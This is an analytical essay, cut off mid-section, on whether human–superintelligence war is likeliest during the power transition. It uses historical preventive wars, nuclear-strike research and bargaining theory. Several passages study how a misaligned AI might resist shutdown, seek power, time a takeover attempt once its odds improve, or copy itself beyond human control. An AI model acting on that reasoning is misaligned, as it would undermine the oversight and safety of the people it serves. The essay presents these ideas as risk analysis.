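# Is war between humans and a superintelligence more likely during the transition than afterwards?

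## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists yet. Some researchers think one could follow, perhaps quickly, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities that can pursue long-term plans. Philosophers, scholars of international relations and AI safety researchers have asked whether such systems could end up at war with humans, and a few have also asked when.

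One answer is that violent conflict between humans and advanced AI is most likely while AI is overtaking human power, and less likely once the balance of power has settled. On this view, AI is too weak to fight before the transition begins, and long afterwards the result of a fight is too obvious for either side to gain by starting one. During the transition, humans who expect to lose their lead have a reason to attack while they can still win, and an AI that expects such an attack has a reason to attack first.

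Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, come close to this position. They argue that humans could stop a hostile AI only before it reached superintelligence, and that both sides might therefore have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. They do not compare that danger with the danger afterwards. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that AI failures become most probable and most serious between the first self-improving AI and the moment when an AI or group of AIs gains global power, and diminish later. But their estimate covered every kind of AI catastrophe, with war as one of several dozen, and they offered little support for the later decline beyond remarking that an AI already in charge seems unlikely to break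 down.

### Who would be fighting

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) describes an AI side that has goals in conflict with human goals, can anticipate an opponent's decisions and plan around them, and has roughly human-level power. It could be one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical copies of a weaker AI, or a corporation or government of different AIs acting under some agreement. It also does not need its own state, since AIs inside existing countries could fight something closer to a civil war.

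A commenter on the online version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that a unified human party facing a unified AI party seems unlikely. Goldstein replied that his argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. That is a fair answer about the AI side, but it doesn't settle who makes up the human side. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an AI could send its own code and engineering instructions to governments with little to lose, and promise to help them towards world domination. Humans would then be on both sides. For the question of timing, "humans" can mean whichever state or coalition has the ability and a reason to attack an AI.

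A war among states over AI, such as one that began with an American strike on Chinese data centres, would not be a war between humans and a superintelligence. Much of the writing about AI and war concerns conflicts among states. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that the risk of nuclear war or another global conflict will rise during a period of very rapid AI progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that AI will give it a decisive advantage. Some of the reasoning also applies to war with a superintelligence, because governments too may fear a rival's growth.

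### War, and takeover without a war

Goldstein defines war as large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal. By this definition, a company that switches off a misbehaving model has not gone to war with it. One night of missile strikes on data centres would be violent, but it would not be sustained if nothing followed. So a first strike, meaning the first attack by either side for any motive, does not necessarily begin a war.

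The definition also leaves out what many people fear most, which is that misaligned AI systems will disempower humans entirely and bring about a future with little in it that humans value. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes this outcome, which could happen without a war if the AI were strong enough. Goldstein sets aside systems dramatically stronger than humans because, as the gap in power grows, the stronger side's losses shrink towards nothing and the conflict stops being a war, just as people who step on an ant-hill are not at war with the ants. Turchin and Denkenberger think that an AI able to build its own nanomachines could probably take over the world without killing anyone. It might kill everyone later, for resources or to remove a minor threat, without meeting organised resistance.

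All of those years would count as peaceful, so a low chance of war after the transition is no evidence that humans are safe then. The risks of war and catastrophe can move in opposite directions, because war requires two sides that are able to fight and a catastrophe does not. If AI ends up so strong that no war is possible, the claim is true but nearly empty. The claim is more interesting if humans could still fight after the transition but choose not to, or if an AI could still lose something by attacking them.

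### The window and the settled period

In the models of war that Goldstein uses, a side's power is its chance of winning. A power shift is a change in that chance over time. The transition window is the period in which AI power is overtaking human power and either side could still win. An AI inside the window is a moderate-power AI, which is too strong for humans to control reliably but could not defeat them without risk or losses.

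The window is defined by the relative power of humans and AI, so it may have no fixed dates. Expert surveys estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, which is not enough to date the window. In the 2017 survey that Turchin and Denkenberger used, researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, gave an earlier date, with even odds of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. But a society with well-defended power grids and weapons systems could keep its lead over an AI that would beat a less careful society. People living through the window might not know it, because, as Goldstein points out, there is no obvious way to convert a score on an AI test into a chance of victory in a conflict.

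The length of the transition is just as uncertain. Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish a hard takeoff, in which one AI gains world domination within weeks or months, from a soft takeoff, in which many AIs develop over years. Goldstein writes of a wide "middle" in the range of AI capabilities where neither side dominates. Another commenter on his post rejected that premise. If the middle is narrow, AI might cross it before humans agree on a plan of attack.

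The settled period is the later time when the balance of power changes little and both sides know roughly what it is. Both conditions matter, since a stable balance is still dangerous if the two sides misjudge it. AI could be far ahead of humans, roughly level with them, or behind because they had halted its development. A technical breakthrough could end the settled period and start another transition.

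### Preventive war and preemptive strikes

A side begins a preventive war when it expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now. It makes a preemptive strike when it attacks because it believes the other side is about to. If a preemptive attacker learned for certain that the other side would do nothing this year, it would stand down, but a preventive attacker would still go ahead, because it worries about what the other side will be able to do later. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, one of Goldstein's examples, was preventive because Israel wanted to stop Iraq from developing a nuclear weapon.

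Writers on AI often use "preemptive" for both preemptive and preventive attacks. *Demonstrating Restraint* follows the standard usage and calls it "preventive" when rivals attack because they fear an American advantage. But *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on whether AI could end great-power rivalry, describes the alternative to a deal as "preemptive war or becoming decisively outgunned within months", although fear of becoming outgunned is a preventive motive. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, likewise writes of humans who "preemptively" shut down an AI that would lose nothing by attempting a takeover. In his model, the humans act because of the AI's incentives and don't need any sign that it has begun an attempt.

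The distinction between preventive and preemptive motives matters because only the preventive motive depends on the transition. It requires a shifting balance of power, so it should fade once the balance settles. A preemptive motive requires only the belief that an attack is near, and a false alarm could create that belief centuries after the transition as well as during it. If most wars between humans and AI would start from false alarms, the case that war is most likely during the transition is much weaker.

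Preventive and preemptive motives can also reinforce each other. Goldstein notes that a rising power may foresee a preventive attack and strike first. If the AI is the rising power, the humans' motive is preventive and the AI's is preemptive. Humans who foresee the AI's response then also have a preemptive reason to attack sooner. Rendall and colleagues call the result a security dilemma, the international relations term for a situation in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe.

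### What "more likely" means

The hazard rate is the chance that war breaks out in a given year, if it has not broken out before. The transition can have a higher hazard rate than the period afterwards and still have a lower total probability of war, if it is much shorter. If the hazard rate is *h* in every year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The rates below are invented for illustration.

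| Period | Chance of war per year | Length | Chance of war within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition window | 2% | 10 years | about 18% |
| Settled period | 0.1% | 10 years | about 1% |
| Settled period | 0.1% | 202 years | about 18% |
| Settled period | 0.1% | 500 years | about 39% |

The risk per year is twenty times as high in the window as in the settled period, but five hundred settled years carry more than twice the window's total risk because there are fifty times as many of them. The answer also depends on whether the settled rate stays above some minimum. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the settled period's total risk would never exceed about 13%, however long the period lasted.

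The claim is best read as one about the hazard rate, the chance of war in a given year if none has happened yet. Writers who expect a peak during the transition base this on conditions in a particular year, such as whether power is shifting and whether either side could still win. Those conditions have no bearing on how many settled years will follow, and the total probability of war depends heavily on that number. We therefore can't estimate how likely humans and AI are to ever fight from an argument about the transition alone.

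A falling hazard rate needs careful interpretation, because it can fall even when nobody's power has changed. Suppose humans have built one of two equally likely kinds of AI and cannot tell which. One kind brings a 4% yearly chance of war and the other brings none, so the yearly chance starts at 2%. After ten years without a war, the probability that they built the dangerous kind has fallen to about 40%, and the yearly chance of war has fallen to 1.6%. Part of any decline after the window could arise in this way.

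### Why an AI might resist shutdown

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what humans want. Goldstein explains that this can happen by accident because developers do not set an AI's goals directly, and a goal that matches their intent during training may diverge from it in new situations. It is still unclear how likely this is for advanced systems. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

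An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal while it is off. It also has a reason to seek power and resources, since these help with almost any goal. It doesn't need to hate humans or be conscious. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that if a human can think of turning a dangerous AI off, an AI smarter than any human would have thought of it too, and prepared.

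Saklakov gives a numerical example of an AI's incentive to take over. The AI earns a reward *r* at each step, values each step at 99% of the one before, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step. Cooperation is then worth about 50*r*. Permanent freedom from shutdown is worth 99*r*, so the AI gains from a takeover if it loses less than about 49*r* by carrying it out. An AI whose goals penalize harming humans heavily enough would never gain from one. Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, but success is uncertain during the transition. If half of all attempts failed and failure meant shutdown, an attempt would be worth at most 49.5*r*, slightly less than cooperation. An AI whose odds are improving therefore has a reason to wait, and humans who understand this have a reason to act before its odds improve.

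The argument for a peak builds on that difference in two ways. First, even if there is a range of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, known as the bargaining range, war can still come if humans expect a much stronger AI to break today's agreement later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can arise even between rational parties with perfect information. Second, humans who fear what AI is becoming may strike first, possibly at a system that would never have attacked them. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, describes an AGI and a humanity that are each vulnerable to the other, and warns that efforts to control the AGI might cause the war they are meant to prevent. Goldstein, however, expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile. He counts this as a cause of war, because such people would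 see nothing to bargain over, but the assumption would also remove their motive to attack early.

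## Preventive wars, and power shifts that passed without war

Humans have never fought a superintelligence, so the evidence on whether a declining side attacks early comes from wars between and within states. In several famous wars, on at least some readings, a declining side did attack early. Many other sides declined without attacking, but these cases are easy to overlook because historians write far less about wars that didn't happen.

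### Sparta and Athens, and three shifts settled by concession

Sparta went to war with Athens in 431 BC. The Spartans had led the Greek defence against Persia half a century earlier, but Athens had since turned an alliance against Persia into an empire, with a fleet that Sparta could not match. Thucydides, an Athenian general who wrote a history of the war, thought the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta made the war inevitable. The Spartans also feared losing allies. Corinth, an important naval ally, had quarrelled with Athens and threatened to look for other allies if Sparta did nothing. King Archidamus advised the Spartans to wait and build up their strength, but they voted for war.

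Historians still disagree about whether Athens was growing more powerful by then. Donald Kagan argued in 1969 that its power had been roughly stable since a peace treaty fifteen years before the war, and that local quarrels and bad decisions caused the war. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* gives more weight to the two rival alliances, which drew all of Greece into the fighting. Kagan's reading makes it harder to treat Sparta as the model of a preventive war. But Athens had recently gained the support of Corcyra's large navy, and the Spartans could reasonably have seen that as a shift in power.

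Two centuries later, Carthage gave way to a stronger rival. It had lost its first war with Rome and then fought a revolt by its own mercenaries, and in 238 BC Rome threatened to attack again. As Baliga and Sjöström recount in *Causes of War* (2024), Carthage avoided that war by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. The concession kept the peace for only twenty years, and Rome eventually destroyed the city.

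Portugal and Spain settled their rivalry over new lands by treaty. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), a Harvard collection of rivalries between rising and ruling powers, describes Portugal as the world leader in exploration until Columbus reached the Americas for Spain in 1492. Rumours then spread in Spain that the Portuguese king was preparing a fleet to seize the islands Columbus had found. Pope Alexander VI drew a line about 320 miles west of the Cape Verde Islands and gave Spain any new lands beyond it. Portugal rejected the line, and the two crowns moved it further west in the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, which also allowed Portugal to trade with India and Africa. The agreement held even after explorers discovered how much of the Americas lay on the Spanish side. Neither crown could easily afford a war, and both feared excommunication, which would have damaged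 their legitimacy at home.

Britain also let a rival overtake it. In 1895 the United States demanded arbitration of a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, and Britain eventually agreed. In 1901 it gave up its claim to a share in any Central American canal, and in 1922 it accepted American equality in battleships. British planners had feared for Canada, which they could not easily defend, and for the naval supremacy on which the empire depended. Historians disagree about why Britain gave way, though their explanations could both be true. Some stress a common language and similar political institutions, while others point out that Germany was closer and more threatening, so Britain needed its ships at home.

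In all three settlements, the declining side could give up something that mattered less to it than what it would have lost in a war. Britain lost its leading position, but the United States never threatened to conquer the British Isles. If humans expected an AI's rise to end in their own disempowerment, no comparably limited concession would be enough for a settlement.

### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

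German leaders in 1914 feared Russia, whose population and industry were growing quickly. Russia had begun a programme to enlarge its army by 1917 and was building railways that would speed its mobilisation. According to the German foreign secretary's later account, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told him that spring that Russia would finish arming within two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. After a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in June, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia and declared war on Russia on 1 August.

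Scholars have long disputed whether this was a preventive war. Baliga and Sjöström cite two other readings. Fred Iklé thought that each power rushed to attack because it feared its enemy would otherwise strike a decisive first blow, which would make the war preemptive. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted territory and commercial expansion, in which case fear was not the main motive. The danger of war would have lasted until Russia had rearmed if Moltke's reasoning is right, but only for a few weeks in July and August if Iklé is right. If Fischer is right, a stable balance of power might not have prevented the war.

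Germany arguably had a better opportunity to attack in 1905 than in 1914. Japan had just defeated Russia, revolution had broken out in Russian cities, and France could expect little help from Russia, its ally. Yet Germany did not attack. Richard Ned Lebow, in *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984), concluded that states usually let such opportunities pass. A temporary advantage therefore does not seem enough to cause a war. Leaders also have to fear what will follow if they wait, and German leaders were much more afraid in 1914 than in 1905.

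Japan's position in 1941 was worse than Germany's, because the United States was already far stronger. Congress had voted for an enormous expansion of the American navy in 1940. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the American government froze Japanese assets, and the freeze became an almost complete oil embargo. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and had perhaps two years' supply in storage. Its naval leaders told the government that any war had to come soon. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December and moved against the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

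Historians dispute how far fear of decline explains Japan's attack on the United States. Japan could have ended the embargo by withdrawing from its conquests in Indochina and China, but its army refused, so the desire to keep an empire could also explain the war. Several Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war but thought their chances would be worse if they waited. Humans who reasoned the same way might attack an AI even if they expected to lose.

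### American decisions not to strike

The United States had atomic bombs for four years before the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and American officials expected their advantage to shrink after that. Some wanted to go to war before it did. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether a duty to future generations might require a war at the best available moment, but a policy paper drafted for him at the end of 1954 rejected preventive war.

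It is still unclear why the United States held back. Many officials thought that starting a war would be immoral and that the public would not support it. The United States also had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe, and nobody knew how to occupy a defeated Soviet Union. By the time the United States had enough bombs, the Soviets could retaliate with nuclear weapons of their own.

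China was a far weaker target. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes President Kennedy as deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. His officials discussed using Taiwanese saboteurs and even tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear plants. In 1963 American diplomats sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action but received no encouragement. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power much less than Kennedy had feared, and that September President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

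The State Department study changed the American estimate of how much power would shift to China. The Americans decided that China's gain would be too small to justify a war, partly because the United States would remain much stronger, even though they had found no way to trust China's promises. It would be harder to reach the same conclusion about an AI that might soon exceed humans at nearly everything.

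The Soviet Union later went through a much larger decline. By the late 1980s its economy was falling behind and its allies in Eastern Europe were breaking away. It still had a huge army and tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, yet its leaders let the alliance collapse and then lost the Soviet Union itself in 1991. The warheads made a war with the United States suicidal, and they also protected the country from invasion while it grew weaker. A declining side with a secure deterrent has less reason to attack early, because it doesn't have to rely on its rival's goodwill once it is weaker.

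Washington faced the decision again in 1994, when inspectors found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants. William Perry, then secretary of defence, later said that the government had been prepared to risk war to stop the programme. The two sides instead signed the Agreed Framework. Fuhrmann reports that fear of the military consequences helped to prevent American attacks on China and North Korea. The Agreed Framework later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so the power shift that American officials had feared still happened.

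### Iraq and Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors monitored it. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Israel was militarily stronger than Iraq, but its prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would have built several nuclear bombs and that Israel would then have been lost. According to Fuhrmann, the strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. It didn't lead to a war because Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate on a significant scale.

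Supporters of the raid credit it with stopping Saddam from getting nuclear weapons. But research summarised by the Belfer Center suggests that the attack led Iraq to make a far more focused and determined effort to build a bomb, which was close to success when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that the peacetime strikes caused some delay. Both findings can be correct if the raid destroyed Iraq's quickest route to a bomb and also convinced Iraq that it needed one.

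The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was preventive too, although President Bush's government called its doctrine "preemption". The United States was not in decline relative to Iraq, but it feared that Iraq would acquire nuclear weapons, or pass chemical or biological weapons to terrorists, and that attacking would then be much more dangerous. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of the other weapons. If the fear was sincere, the United States therefore fought a preventive war over a power shift that wasn't taking place. Historians still disagree about whether the fear was the main motive, since members of the government also hoped to install a democracy and to demonstrate American strength after the attacks of September 2001.

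Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* in early 2012, during another period of speculation about an attack on Iran. They counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, both by Israel, on Osiraq and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel had fought multiple wars with each country before striking it. It had no comparable history with Iran, which had also spread its plants over many sites, some of them possibly secret. They therefore thought an attack was less likely than the media coverage implied, and unlikely to work.

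Israel and Iran then fired missiles directly at each other in 2024. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day campaign against Iranian nuclear and military sites, and the United States joined it. Israel's defence minister called the first strikes preemptive, although the threat Israel described was mostly a bomb that Iran had not yet built. Fuhrmann and Kreps's article was wrong if read as a forecast for the following decade and a half, but the condition it had identified, a history of violence between the two states, was in place by the time of the attack.

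Their doubts about whether an attack would work have held up better. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the campaign began, according to an IAEA estimate in Cyprus Mail's *Iran wants diplomacy to end war, US says terms unacceptable* (2026), and it is unclear how much survived. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report seen by Reuters and cited in the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *لا قيود على التخصيب ولا تفتيش لأصفهان* (2026).

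The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit its nuclear sites a second time. Iran struck Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. A ceasefire followed in April. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum. It would have waived sanctions and required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The deal soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war, as The Times of Israel reported in *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

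By early December 2026 there was still no peace agreement. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran refused to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions. In CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, President Trump says that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel has a new government. The New Arab's *Third US aircraft carrier arrives, Iran says tankers hit mines* reports that Iran will not let inspectors into its damaged nuclear sites until the war ends permanently. Trump has defended the war as necessary to prevent an Iranian bomb, while Iran denies that it is developing one, according to Fakti's *Trump Awaits Steps from Iran to End the War*.

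The strikes on Iran were meant to stop a power shift. They have made the shift much harder to observe, and the first campaign didn't remove the motive for a second one. A human strike on an AI could similarly prolong the transition window if it destroyed some of the AI's hardware and left humans unsure of what remained.

### What the counts measure

Individual cases cannot show how often power shifts end in war. In the best-known attempt to count them, Graham Allison and his team at the Belfer Center found 16 cases since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. According to the Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team relied on leading historians' judgments about which powers were rising or ruling, and counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The team says it tried to include every case to avoid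 the question of whether a sample was representative.

Critics doubt that the list is complete or consistent. Researchers at New York University who tried to replicate the project found no formal definition of "ruling power" or "rising power", and noted that it relied heavily on a single reference history to settle disagreements. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, adds that the selection may be biased and that the count leaves out other causes. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* proposes alliances as one such cause. Nine of the ten cases with alliances led to war, compared with three of the six without. This is suggestive, but with only sixteen cases, at least nine of the twelve wars would fall among those ten about 12% of the time even if alliances made no difference.

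Twelve of sixteen is 75%, but even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Three of the four peaceful cases date from the twentieth century or later, so the older wars may be a poor guide to the present.

A more basic problem for the question of timing is that the count has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how often pairs of powers fought when their relative strength was stable. The Belfer Center reports that only six of the 95 interstate wars since 1816 meet its criteria, so the other 89 began in some other way. We also can't calculate the annual risk of war without knowing how long each transition lasted. If 75% of transitions end in war and the risk is constant throughout, it would be about 4.5% a year for transitions of 30 years, but only 0.8% for transitions of 170 years. The Case File treats the Ottoman challenge to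 the Habsburgs as a single case, although the wars it lists for that case run from 1526 to 1699.

In the same case summaries, either the declining or the rising side may attack first. Francis I of France, the declining power, feared encirclement by the Habsburgs and pushed his allies to invade Habsburg lands. Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden was the rising power when he invaded northern Germany in 1630, and he told his nobles that the Habsburgs would attack Sweden if nobody resisted them in time. His case supports the concern that a rising AI might attack because it expects humans to try to contain it.

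Preemptive wars, which a state begins mainly because it expects to be attacked very soon, seem to be much rarer. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter found only three among the interstate wars between 1816 and 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. These counts depend heavily on how historians interpret motives. Others, for example, classify the First World War as preventive.

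Reiter's finding offers some support for the view that the risk of war peaks during the transition. Preemptive motives can outlast the transition, but if they rarely cause wars, they add little to the risk afterwards. This support is limited because most of the states he studied needed days or weeks to prepare an attack, which gave diplomats time to act and leaders time to recognise a false alarm. An AI's cyberattack, or a human attempt to shut down an AI, might leave the other side only minutes to respond.

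The record is more detailed for nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found three conditions that made attacking or considering it more likely: previous violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target, and divergent foreign policy interests. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and obtained the same estimate for violent conflict, according to an online atlas of replications. That confirms the calculation, but it doesn't test the judgments about which cases to include.

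Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter states from attacking. This seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's account of American restraint towards China and North Korea, and with several other cases he describes. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected a severe political reaction. Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical study put attacks and serious plans in the same category. The likely consequences of an attack may do little to stop leaders from planning one but much more to stop them from carrying it out.

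States have abandoned more serious plans to attack nuclear facilities than they have carried out in peacetime. Besides the American and Indian cases, Fuhrmann describes Egyptian plans to destroy Israel's Dimona facility in 1967, a Soviet proposal in the 1970s to attack a South African plant, and South Korean interest in raiding the North's reactor site in 1991. The Soviet Union also considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test. Many more nuclear programmes, including those of Britain and France, never came close to being attacked.

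In a statistical study, *Unfair fights*, Schub (2017) examined states whose rivals were pursuing nuclear weapons. He found that the risk of conflict was greatest when a dominant power faced a rising state that was still weak in conventional arms. The risk was not especially high when the rising state was about to draw level. If this also holds for AI, humans would be most inclined to attack early, while they could still win easily. That may be before the transition window opens, when an attack might only involve switching off a computer.

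Sobek, Foster and Robison compared states at different stages of a nuclear weapons programme. They found that the closer a state came to having a bomb, the more likely another state was to attack it. Once it had the bomb, that risk fell sharply, although not below the risk for states that had never sought one. Of the research on states, this study comes closest to directly testing whether risk peaks during a transition, and its findings support the claim that it does.

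The result may partly reflect which states acquired the bomb. Nobody had managed to stop their programmes, so they may have been unusually hard to attack from the start. More importantly, the study measured the danger to the rising state. A nuclear arsenal protects its owner, and an AI powerful enough to retaliate might likewise be safe from human attack, but that would not make humans safe from the AI.

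### Civil war after a change of regime

Conflict within a country may be a better guide than conflict between countries. Goldstein compares AIs and humans in one country to two ethnic groups, and notes that most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most war deaths. Political scientists have also measured the risk of civil war soon after a political transition and long after it, a comparison that Allison's count lacks.

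Hegre, Ellingsen, Gates and colleagues (2001), in *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?*, used data from 1816 to 1992 to separate two possible causes of civil war: a recent change of regime and the type of regime. They found that a recent change raised the risk of civil war, whether the country had become more democratic or less, and that this effect faded with time. But regimes between democracy and dictatorship remained more prone to civil war even after they had time to stabilise.

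The first result supports the idea that transitions are dangerous. The second implies that a settled period can also be dangerous if the arrangement satisfies neither side. Goldstein imagines partial legal protections for AIs as a step toward full rights, and a country that stopped at that step might resemble one of these intermediate regimes. The comparison is loose, and later work has weakened the second result. James Vreeland showed in 2008 that the index used to identify intermediate regimes partly reflected political violence, so some of these regimes' apparent effect on civil war was built into the measure. When he removed the affected components, the relationship largely disappeared.

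Barry Posen, in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (1993), explained why the collapse of a central government can lead to war between groups that had lived together peacefully. Each group loses its protector and must defend itself. Its neighbours cannot tell whether its new weapons are for defence or attack, so they look to history to judge its intentions. The worst episodes are often the easiest to remember. A group that is temporarily stronger may also decide to fight before its advantage disappears. Posen compared the Serbs and Croats, who went to war in 1991, with Russia and Ukraine, which did not at the time. He thought the nuclear weapons then on Ukrainian soil were one reason for the difference.

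Ukraine's later history fits poorly with a simple theory that transitions are more dangerous than settled periods. The Soviet collapse passed without a war between Russia and Ukraine, and Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons by 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, after more than twenty years in which both countries had governments, borders and treaties. The war could be attributed to a new power shift, since Russia had recovered its strength and feared that Ukraine was moving permanently towards the West. But if every late war counts as evidence of a new transition, the claim that settled periods are safer cannot be tested.

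James Fearon's *Commitment Problems and the Spread of Ethnic Conflict* (1998) focuses on minorities in newly independent states. A new government is weak at first but grows stronger once it controls the army, the police and the courts. It may promise to protect a minority, but the minority cannot enforce that promise later and may prefer to fight for independence at once. Fearon's main example was the Serbs of Croatia, who took up arms with help from the Yugoslav army as Croatia became independent in 1991. Four years later a much stronger Croatian army retook most of their territory, and the great majority of them fled. They had been right to fear becoming weaker, although the war they fought in the meantime had done much to make their neighbours hostile.

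If humans expected AIs to run more and more of the economy and government, they would be in the position of a minority about to lose power. Groups in that position don't always fight. White South Africans controlled a powerful army and, until they dismantled it, a small nuclear arsenal. They gave up their monopoly on political power in 1994 after negotiating a constitution that protected individual rights and property. Thousands of people died in political violence during the transition, but the white government and its main opponents did not fight a civil war. The white minority kept most of its wealth, which made losing political control easier to accept. It also had good reason to think that the new government would still need its skills and investment, whereas a superintelligence might not need anything that humans could offer.

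### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Humans are building the AI that could overtake them, and while they control it, they have a peaceful alternative to preventive war that almost no declining state has had. A company that owns an AI can stop training it or disconnect it, and a government can require the company to do so. Israel, by contrast, could not order Iraq to stop work on its reactor, and Germany had no authority over the Russian army.

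Ownership also creates reasons not to stop an AI's growth. The company profits from the AI, and a government may depend on it for defence, so those best able to stop its growth might be the least willing to. People who do not own any AI would have more reason to fear it but could do less about it without attacking someone else's property or territory. Such an attack could start a war among states. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of a preventive war among states over AGI to be low in absolute terms.

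Attacking an AI becomes much less useful once it has copied itself. Israel needed to destroy only one reactor in Iraq, whereas Iran's many sites and missing uranium have frustrated two campaigns. An AI that had copied itself to computers in many countries would be harder still to eliminate, because a single surviving copy might restore the rest. The best time for humans to strike might therefore end when the AI first spreads beyond their control, even if it is still far weaker than they are. Before then, large AI systems depend on specialised chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are easier to find than a copied file.

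An AI may also have no territory of its own. Carthage could give up Sardinia, and Spain and Portugal could draw a line on a map. A treaty between humans and an AI would probably have to divide things like computing power, energy and legal rights, which are harder to separate and might change in value as the AI improved. Goldstein adds that an AI might have no cities or civilians. Human states have sometimes limited their wars by sparing each other's cities and civilians, but it isn't obvious what humans could offer to spare if an AI spared theirs.

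The conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified give conflicting predictions about AI. Humans and AIs have never fought a war with each other, which by Fuhrmann and Kreps's evidence makes a human attack less likely. But autocratic states attract attacks partly because outsiders cannot see how they make decisions, and AI systems are also hard to understand from the outside. Nobody knows which would matter more. Every declining state or people at least knew that its rival was human, and could draw on long experience of what human rivals do after they win.

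## Why a fast shift in power can rule out a deal

War destroys part of what the two sides want, so both could do better by agreeing on a division that reflects who would probably win and sharing what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that the central puzzle about war is what prevents two rational sides from reaching such an agreement. One of his answers applies only while power is shifting, and it is the main theoretical reason to expect more danger during a transition than after it.

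### Why some deal should always beat a war

In Fearon's simplest example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

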